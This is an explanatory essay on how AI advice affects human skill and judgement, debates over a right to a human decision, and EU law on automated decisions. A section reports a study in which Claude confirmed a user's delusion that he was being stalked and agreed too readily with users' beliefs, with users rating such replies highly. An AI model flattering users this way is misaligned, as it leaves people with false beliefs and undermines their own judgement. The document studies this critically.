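The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

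*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of deskilling.

The Hospitalist also reports that once the centres had AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it, so doctors could not have reserved it for certain patients. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall.

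A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
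|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Between the first and last periods, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, roughly what one would expect by chance. The trial could have missed a modest effect, though, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

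Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect a box to appear around a growth may search the screen less actively, and may recover the habit once they know no box will appear. This would explain both results, but doctors who switch between working with and without AI every day might still search less actively when working without it.

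People who rely on AI may also fail to develop skills in the first place. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which students gave each other better feedback on their work when an AI tool prompted them. When the researchers removed the tool, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations than doctors who trained without it, although the study included only six doctors.

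Many lost skills do not matter much to autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to write code alone if she writes better code with AI. Agnes could forget how to lay out a formal letter and come to little harm, but she needs to be able to tell whether it expresses what she means.

### When advice improves a decision

Accuracy improved with AI in these studies, though sometimes only modestly. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covered 17,604 bowel examinations. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those with AI and 27.3% of those without it. The additional adenomas were mostly tiny, and AI made no significant difference to how often doctors found advanced adenomas. Among the Norwegian doctors, AI helped those with the least experience.

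Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that gives someone accurate evidence she can follow and dispute makes her more responsive to reasons, even though it changes her mind.

Advice can also widen a person's options. Agnes may not know that she can appeal, or may not understand the office's letter. An assistant that explains the letter, finds the deadline and drafts an appeal gives her a practical choice she did not have. Withholding this help to avoid influencing her would not make her more independent.

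### What people hand over in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do outside the laboratory by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was in part studying its own product.

They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her to rank economic growth above nature when she does not really think that way. Or she might value the forest but let the assistant write a public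 comment that fails to express her view.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They had a language model rate this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort beliefs was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For values and actions, it was severe if a user systematically left moral judgements to Claude or asked it to make many decisions across different parts of life. On a test set, the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

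Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, though, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

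Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing things, which it seldom did. For example, it replied "CONFIRMED" to a user who believed that relatives and intelligence services were stalking him. When Claude supplied a judgement or a script, the user had usually asked for it. Some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and when to send it.

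A conversation can have the potential to distort someone's judgement without harming them. Sharma and colleagues note that this potential also exists between doctors and patients, and asking a friend "Was I wrong?" would count in much the same way. They found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people regretted a message drafted by Claude as soon as they had sent it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a conversation to say that they regret what they did.

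In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of "thumbs up" ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often including regret. People who adopt a false belief usually do not know it is false, so their approval is not evidence that the advice was good for them.

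This gives developers a bad incentive, because they use people's ratings to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. On prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the share of such answers much. The incentive was therefore weaker than one would expect from the ratings alone, but the model's scores also did little to discourage disempowering answers.

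### A test for assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures AI assistants' behaviour rather than users'. It tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Language models write the simulated requests and grade the replies, which makes the test easy to repeat on new models.

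The assistants showed low to moderate support for agency, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so the overall score alone would have hidden a weakness that matters a great deal for authenticity.

The benchmark can show how an assistant tends to behave, but not how it affects the person using it. Its standards are also debatable. An assistant that encourages learning helps someone who wants to learn to write appeals, but Agnes, who has a deadline tomorrow, may just want the letter. The assistant should leave the decision to her, but it would be more useful if it gave an opinion on her chances, with its reasons and how sure it was, than if it refused to give one.

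### What short studies cannot measure

Nearly all of these experiments lasted no more than one session. They can show that an assistant changes what people write, answer or say they believe that day, but not whether months of advice change how well people know what they want.

There are some hints that AI advice affects people's judgement after they stop receiving it. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI. When they then did the task without it, they still made more of the errors that it had made. But they did only one unaided task, immediately afterwards. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions add up, because acting on a value taken from an AI changes the situation in which a person makes her next choice. They could not test this with their data, because they analysed each conversation separately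 and could not follow anyone over time.

A better study would record people's aims and opinions, randomly assign some of the people to use an AI assistant for a year, and later ask everyone to make decisions without it. Researchers would have trouble finding people who don't already use an assistant or who would give theirs up for a year. Even then, a change in someone's aims would be as hard to interpret as Alice's new taste for concerts.

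Researchers can still look for warning signs, such as people being unable to explain a decision without opening the chat or to recognise where an opinion came from. Checking for these would give better evidence about people's judgement than a satisfaction rating taken at the end of a conversation.

### Designing advice that protects judgement

In "Autonomy by Design", Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI differs from most other tools because it gives few signs that it is failing. People can see when a shovel is cracked, and a radiographer can see that a patient has breathed during a scan. A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks like a right one, so people cannot tell when to stop and think. In the experiments the paper cites, the usual technical explanations of an AI's output did not help people reject wrong answers more often.

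Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings about particular cases instead. A system could warn the user when a request is unlike anything in the data it learned from, or when it cannot take an important fact into account. One American system uses records of the medicines a patient has bought to estimate whether she is addicted to opioids, but it does not distinguish her own painkillers from those for her pet. A note that some prescriptions came from a vet would give the doctor a reason to doubt the result. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether such warnings work. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, which is a reason for caution, although those warnings were about the assistant's general bias and not a specific mistake that the user could check.

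Their second proposal is to change how people and AI divide work. People lose concentration and practice when their only job is to correct a machine that is usually right. In one study, consultants who had a language model write the first draft of a report did 23% worse at problem-solving than those who wrote it themselves. Buijsman and colleagues prefer arrangements in which people still do the whole task. For example, a car can nudge the steering wheel while the driver keeps driving. A radiologist can read a breast scan without seeing the AI's separate reading, and the patient has further tests if either finds something. Where people and AI have to share a task, as in programming, regular practice without AI can maintain people's skills.

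Agnes could apply the same idea by writing down what she wants and what she thinks her chances are before she opens the chat. She would then have her own view to compare with the assistant's, and she would notice if hers changed.

To support authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "choice frictions", which make people pause before they decide. An assistant might ask Agnes what matters most to her about the rent dispute before recommending night shifts, or show her the best case for appealing next to the best case for letting it go. Both would take time, and the approval ratings for Claude suggest that many users would prefer a quick and agreeable answer. Users would also soon click through a pause that came before every reply, as they do with privacy policies, so designers would have to save pauses for decisions people would regret making without thinking.

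## Why should anyone be entitled to a human decision?

Agnes would still have a complaint about the benefits office even if she got excellent advice about appealing. A fraud score led to the suspension of her rent support, and she may feel that a person should have made that decision. People who defend a right to a human decision cite dignity, the chance to be heard, attention to unusual facts, mercy, and the need for someone to answer for the result. Some of these reasons might require a human to make the first decision, while others require only a human on appeal or a fair procedure that a machine could run.

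The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) made the best-known case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He points out that every automated decision already involves people, who choose the data and the goal, so a right to some human involvement would add nothing. He instead takes the right to mean that a human must consider the case after the machine has classified the person.

### Dignity

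*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a machine's decision can be unjust even when human experts agree that it is correct. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to take ownership of the decision. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* adds that having power over another person's fate implies ranking above them, so letting machines decide people's fates may suggest that machines rank above people.

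The case of Eric Loomis complicates this argument. A Wisconsin judge referred to Loomis's risk scores when sentencing him to prison. *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) maintains that using the scores wronged him, even though he may have received the same sentence without them. If that is right, having a human decision-maker is not enough, because a human judge sentenced Loomis.

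Huq doubts that people treat each other with more dignity than machines do. A claimant may have to describe her troubles to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or takes a dislike to her. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is a good reply for benefits decisions, and some claimants might well prefer software. It is less convincing for prison sentences, because sparing a defendant embarrassment does not meet the demand that someone take responsibility for locking him up. Dignity may require a human to make the first decision about a prison sentence, but for Agnes's rent support it seems enough that she can ask for a human decision.

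### Being heard and having unusual facts considered

People may want a hearing for its own sake or because it could change the result. Huq finds little support for the first reason in American law, where a lawyer usually speaks for the defendant. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people comply more readily with officials who have listened to them, though other researchers have challenged that evidence. In any case, Agnes would gain little from telling her story to someone who could not restore her payments.

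The second interest is easier to defend. Huq retells Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into the result.

Rubel and colleagues describe how Houston's school district scored its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and set out to remove 85% of those the algorithm rated ineffective. When the district found a mistake in a teacher's score, it refused to correct it. A correction would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score. The teachers needed a procedure for checking and correcting their scores, and the district's human managers had decided not to provide one.

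Some facts never reach the data. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They searched for simple rules that reproduced each magistrate's decisions, but about 18% of the decisions fitted none of the good rules. They read the records of 100 of these cases, and every one involved an error on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate knew but the database lacked. For example, two defendants might both be charged with family assault, although one assault was much more violent.

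Magistrates evidently use facts that the database does not contain, though this does not show that they use them well. In response, Huq proposes improving the data, and he adds that new facts are irrelevant when the law lists in advance everything that counts. But nobody can add a database field for every unusual fact before it arises.

Technology has weakened this argument for a human decision-maker since Huq wrote. A language model can read a letter about Agnes's two paydays even if no database has a field for them. Agnes needs a decision-maker that can take in unexpected evidence and act on it, and this need not always be a person. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) come close to this view in *What we owe to decision-subjects*. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They treat this as a weighty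 reason against opaque systems, which leaves room for a machine that people can understand and correct.

### Mercy and discretion

Suppose Agnes had missed a deadline because her mother was dying, and the rules allowed no excuses. An official might waive the deadline, but software that applied the rules correctly would not. Huq replies that by definition nobody is entitled to mercy, so it cannot be the basis of a right.

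This reply is incomplete, because Agnes may have no right to mercy and still reasonably object to a system in which nobody has the power to show it. Meeting that objection requires a human with discretion at some stage, most naturally on appeal, but not necessarily for the initial decision.

But judges use discretion differently, so people who hope for mercy from a human judge also risk getting a harsh one. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Huq cites research finding that differences between judges' sentences then roughly doubled, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

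### Someone to answer for the decision

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that public authority must be traceable to a human decision-maker, and it is not traceable if the chain of authorisation ends in an algorithm. Better technology would not solve this problem, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for any human to second-guess it.

Agnes needs someone who will answer for the decision in her case. One objection is that a human is already responsible, because an official chose the benefits office's software and approved its threshold. But he can answer only for the general rule. He may never have heard of Agnes, and he cannot explain why the office ignored her payslips.

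A person's signature is not enough to make a ruling a human decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have AI recommend rulings on contested unemployment benefits, using hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if he agreed. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee would be formally responsible, but he would have very little time to form his own view.

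Human decision-makers have one advantage over software, which *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out: a lawyer can cross-examine them. But an expert with access to the software can test it more exactly than anyone can test an official. If an applicant scores 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, the expert can change one fact at a time and see which change would raise her score past the threshold. Agnes could benefit from both kinds of scrutiny, and neither requires a human to have made the original decision.

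### The case for a better machine

Huq also argues that human review can make matters worse. A reviewer will correct some of the machine's mistakes but may also reverse some of its correct decisions, and dishonest claimants will appeal alongside honest ones. He expects wealth, class and knowledge to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

How much this matters depends on how good the machine is. The model in the earlier example flagged 950 honest claimants and 400 fraudulent ones. Suppose that all of them appeal, and that the reviewer clears 80% of the honest claimants and is fooled by 30% of the fraudulent ones. The reviewer corrects 760 mistakes and makes 120 new ones. Now suppose that a much better model flags 1,000 people, only 50 of whom are honest. The same reviewer corrects 40 mistakes and makes 285. If s is the honest share of those who appeal, review reduces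 the number of mistakes only when

0.8s > 0.3(1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 27%. Counting mistakes in this way treats them as equally bad, though. Even with the better model, review would be worthwhile if wrongly stopping an honest claimant's rent support were more than about seven times as bad as wrongly paying a dishonest one (285 ÷ 40), leaving aside the cost of the reviews. Since an honest claimant may lose her home, that is a reasonable view to take.

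Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Auditors would look for faults that affect everyone, including people who never appeal. He excludes decisions for which there is too little data or nothing suitable to predict, and those that require moral judgement. These exclusions cover many decisions, since whether to excuse a missed deadline is partly a moral question.

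*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) replies to arguments that start from human failings by saying that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) calls for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. The second paper answers Huq better, because audits and appeals are compatible. An audit that improves the model next year does not help Agnes pay her rent this month, and her appeal might alert the auditors to the problem with paydays.

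Some people who sympathise with the right also no longer believe it works in its current form. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the motives for Europe's version, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed to serve any of them. He proposes involving humans before, after and above individual decisions, and giving people other ways to contest them.

### What the bail studies found

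Much of the case for letting machines decide comes from research on bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The best-known study, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to train a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, following the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by about 40% without more missed court dates.

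Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for his hearing, just as a bank never finds out whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this problem, known as selective labels, and cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers are misleading about a model's accuracy for all applicants.

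Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, and both see similar defendants because the court assigns cases roughly at random. The researchers know how the 90 people released by lenient judges behaved, so they can have the model pick the ten riskiest to detain and compare the behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the 80 released by strict judges. This method can only test the effect of detaining more people than lenient judges do. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would behave like similar defendants who had gone free.

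The study is strong evidence that software can predict missed hearings better than judges do, but weaker evidence that software should decide, since a judge may also care about violence or a defendant's children. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the model, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they detained.

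The Texas study adds evidence that human decisions are inconsistent. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate decided them the same way 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Models of two of the magistrates produced opposite decisions in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under. Some of this disagreement may reflect facts missing from the database, so the matched cases may have been less alike than they seemed. Still, if a defendant in Harris County has a right to a human decision, that decision depends heavily on which magistrate makes it. Manchanda and colleagues think people will always need recourse to a human, partly because errors in court data are common, and they do not conclude that software should replace the magistrates.

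### What people want from the decision-maker

People object to some automated decisions more than others. In an experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018), participants read about decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They considered the two equally fair at assigning work and scheduling, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, partly because it lacked intuition. On this evidence, Agnes might accept software that sets her shifts but resent software that rejects her nursing application.

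People may care less about having a human oversee an automated decision than about being able to contest it. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge an automated loan decision, and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. The participants were imagining a loan, however, and people who have actually lost their rent support may feel differently.

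The result also affects how fair people think a decision is. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, review an experiment comparing five styles of explanation, in which whether the decision was favourable affected perceived fairness more than the style did. An institution therefore can't tell whether its procedure is fair by asking only the people it approved.

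Preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 after pressure from residents, went back to human judgement and found far fewer. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that such preferences may fade as people get used to machines. If they do, arguments from dignity will be somewhat weaker for benefits and loans, but Agnes will still need a way to correct a mistake.

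### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026 a public dispute began over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than they are. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly defended human control.

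The report also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he responded that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes AI governing society, but Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks more independence is often desirable when AI is completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

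The distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination, but less clear for the benefits office. Comparing Agnes's payslips with her claim is a task, and software may do it better than a clerk. Stopping her rent support because of that comparison is also a minor use of government power, and greater accuracy does not settle who should have the authority to do it.

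## What right to a human decision does European law give?

European law restricts what machines may decide about people, but it does not give everyone a right to have a human decide. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It applies only to serious decisions that no human has meaningfully considered, and it allows many of these as long as the person can ask for a human to step in afterwards. For most decisions, this right to ask for a human afterwards is roughly what the arguments from dignity and mercy supported in Agnes's case.

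### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public offices and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The stricter rule for courts would arguably have ruled out the risk scores in Eric Loomis's case. A ban on purely automated decisions would not have helped him, because a human judge passed the sentence.

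The EU took up the weaker version. Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered only processing meant to evaluate someone's personal qualities, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces how the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept this rule as Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling. Each country had to write the directive into its own law, but the GDPR applies directly throughout the EU.

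### When Article 22 applies

The right to a human decision applies only if a case meets three conditions. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators add university admissions.

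The suspension of Agnes's rent support has a legal effect, and her rejection by the nursing college has a similarly significant effect. Article 22 covers both decisions if software alone made them. It rarely covers a ranked feed, because the position of one post has no comparable effect, and Rijo notes that it does not restrict most advertising either. The AI assistant that played down her chance to appeal made no decision about her, so Article 22 does not apply to its advice, however much it influenced her.

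Decisions outside Article 22 still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that surveyed the case law, explains that the organisation making the decision needs a lawful ground for using people's data, must treat them fairly and must tell them what it is doing with the data. If the benefits office had recorded Agnes's income wrongly, she could demand a correction even if a caseworker had made the decision.

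### Three exceptions and three safeguards

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. An organisation may base such a decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it must protect the person's rights in either case.

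An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards do not automatically apply when a law authorises the decision. Article 22 then requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. According to the preamble, these measures should include human intervention, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is.

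A benefits office will normally rely on a law, so whether Agnes can demand a human reviewer depends largely on what her country's parliament has written. Someone refused a credit card by a bank's software, by contrast, has that right directly under the GDPR. Agnes may have a good right of appeal under ordinary benefits law, but Article 22 does not guarantee it.

The contract exception covers only "necessary" automated decisions, and the regulators interpret that word narrowly in their guidelines. An automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. In the guidelines' example, an employer who has received tens of thousands of applications might be able to use the exception for the first sift. A nursing college with 300 applicants would find it harder to argue that its staff could not read the applications.

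People often consent without reading what they are agreeing to, a problem Yeung identified with privacy policies. The GDPR also requires consent to be both explicit and freely given. A driver who must accept automated management or lose his work can hardly consent freely, so the consent exception is of limited use to employers and platforms.

The safeguards also leave much unspecified. The GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, or up to three months if the request is complex. It does not require the organisation to suspend the original decision in the meantime. Someone who wants a credit card may be able to wait a month, but Agnes could fall behind with her rent. Article 22 also does not set out what the human must do, beyond giving her a real chance to contest the result. To contest it well, she would need to know the reasons for it, which she can request under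 other articles of the GDPR.

### Prohibition or right to object?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" automated decisions of this kind, and lawyers disagreed for years about what that meant. Some treated it like a right to object, which would let an organisation automate its decisions until somebody complained. Others read it as a prohibition that applies from the start unless one of the exceptions is met.

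The article's wording supports the first reading, as does its place in a chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. The exceptions support the second, because an organisation would have no reason to obtain explicit consent if an automated decision were lawful whenever the person did not object.

The choice between these readings matters most to people who do not know that software is making decisions about them. Agnes had never heard of the fraud model, so she could not have objected to it before it suspended her rent support. Under a prohibition, the office needs a legal basis before it switches the model on, and a regulator can step in even if no claimant has complained.

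Regulators adopted the second reading in their guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed it in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Article 22 applies even if the individual does not invoke it. The ruling settled the question for the current text of the article, though the European Commission has since proposed to rewrite it.

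### How much human involvement is enough?

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every score. The regulators' guidelines, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, were meant to prevent this. They require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

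Guidelines do not bind courts, but some courts had already reached similar conclusions. The Future of Privacy Forum's survey found that processing could count as "solely automated" despite some human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to the ride-hailing company Uber in April 2023.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court held that Article 22 applied, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. A company that says a human made a decision must therefore be prepared to show what that person did.

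The court also ruled on less dramatic decisions the same day. It treated Uber's software for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares as automated decision-making, along with the fraud scores and earnings profiles that its rival Ola used in allocating work. One poorly paid trip makes little difference to a driver, but his income depends on thousands of trips. The rulings thus gave some legal weight to what Danaher calls micro-domination.

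### When a credit score counts as a decision

In both Amsterdam cases, the company that produced the score also acted on it, but often a separate organisation produces the score. SCHUFA, for example, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the SCHUFA case, explains that the agency's software typically calculates a score, which the lender considers together with other factors, and that the lender usually refuses credit if the score is low.

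A lender had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but said the weights it gave to different facts were a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

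If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had trouble getting an answer from anyone. The lender, which made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have been covered by Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Bristows reports that the court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways".

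This test depends on how much the score determines the outcome, not just on whether a human was present. It can therefore apply when a bank clerk routinely follows the score, without anyone having to prove what the clerk was thinking. But the judges did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Suppose another lender refuses 60% of people with low scores and 30% of everyone else. The score clearly affects that lender's decisions, but it is uncertain whether Article 22 would apply.

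Even a very high rate of agreement with a model may not show that a person is merely copying it. A careful loan officer who made up her own mind would refuse most of the people whom an accurate model rated as bad risks. To distinguish her from a clerk who copies the score, a court would have to look at what information she has, how long she spends on each case and what happens when she disagrees with the model.

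Austrian courts have faced this problem with AMAS, software the public employment service developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. AMAS sorts jobseekers into groups that affect how much support they receive, but the service said its counsellors would always make the final decision. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) examine whether AMAS falls under Article 22 after the SCHUFA judgment. The Austrian regulator blocked the system in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban because humans would decide. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the AMAS result determined what counsellors did, even if they formally had the last word.

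The SCHUFA judgment could help Agnes if the benefits office bought its fraud scores from a company, because she might then have rights against the company too. Her case might still be hard to resolve, because the company could correct her score but only the office could restore her rent support, and its staff might not know how to check the score.

### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software lock drivers out of their accounts. It is the second-largest GDPR fine to date and the most prominent use of Article 22.

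The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which then complained to the French regulator on their behalf. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch regulator led the investigation and worked with its French counterpart, as the GDPR requires in cross-border cases.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it detected possible fraud or the ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Nobody assessed the case before the driver lost access, and drivers could earn nothing through Uber while they were locked out.

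Some of the French drivers were suspected of taking unnecessary detours to increase their fares, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. The lack of a human matters here because a driver who detours around an accident and one who cheats a tourist may have similar routes on a map, and a person could often tell them apart by talking to them briefly.

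The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the regulator's findings on incidents between 2018 and 2022, though Gore-Langton dates them to 2020–2022. The regulator found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22, as well as Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." On this view, an automatic lock-out is still an automated decision even if the driver can complain afterwards. The chance to complain is one of the safeguards a company must provide if an exception allows it to automate the decision.

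The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the regulator could have fined it up to about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was 46% of that. The regulator has not published how many drivers the system affected or how it divided the fine between the two violations, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the amount was proportionate.

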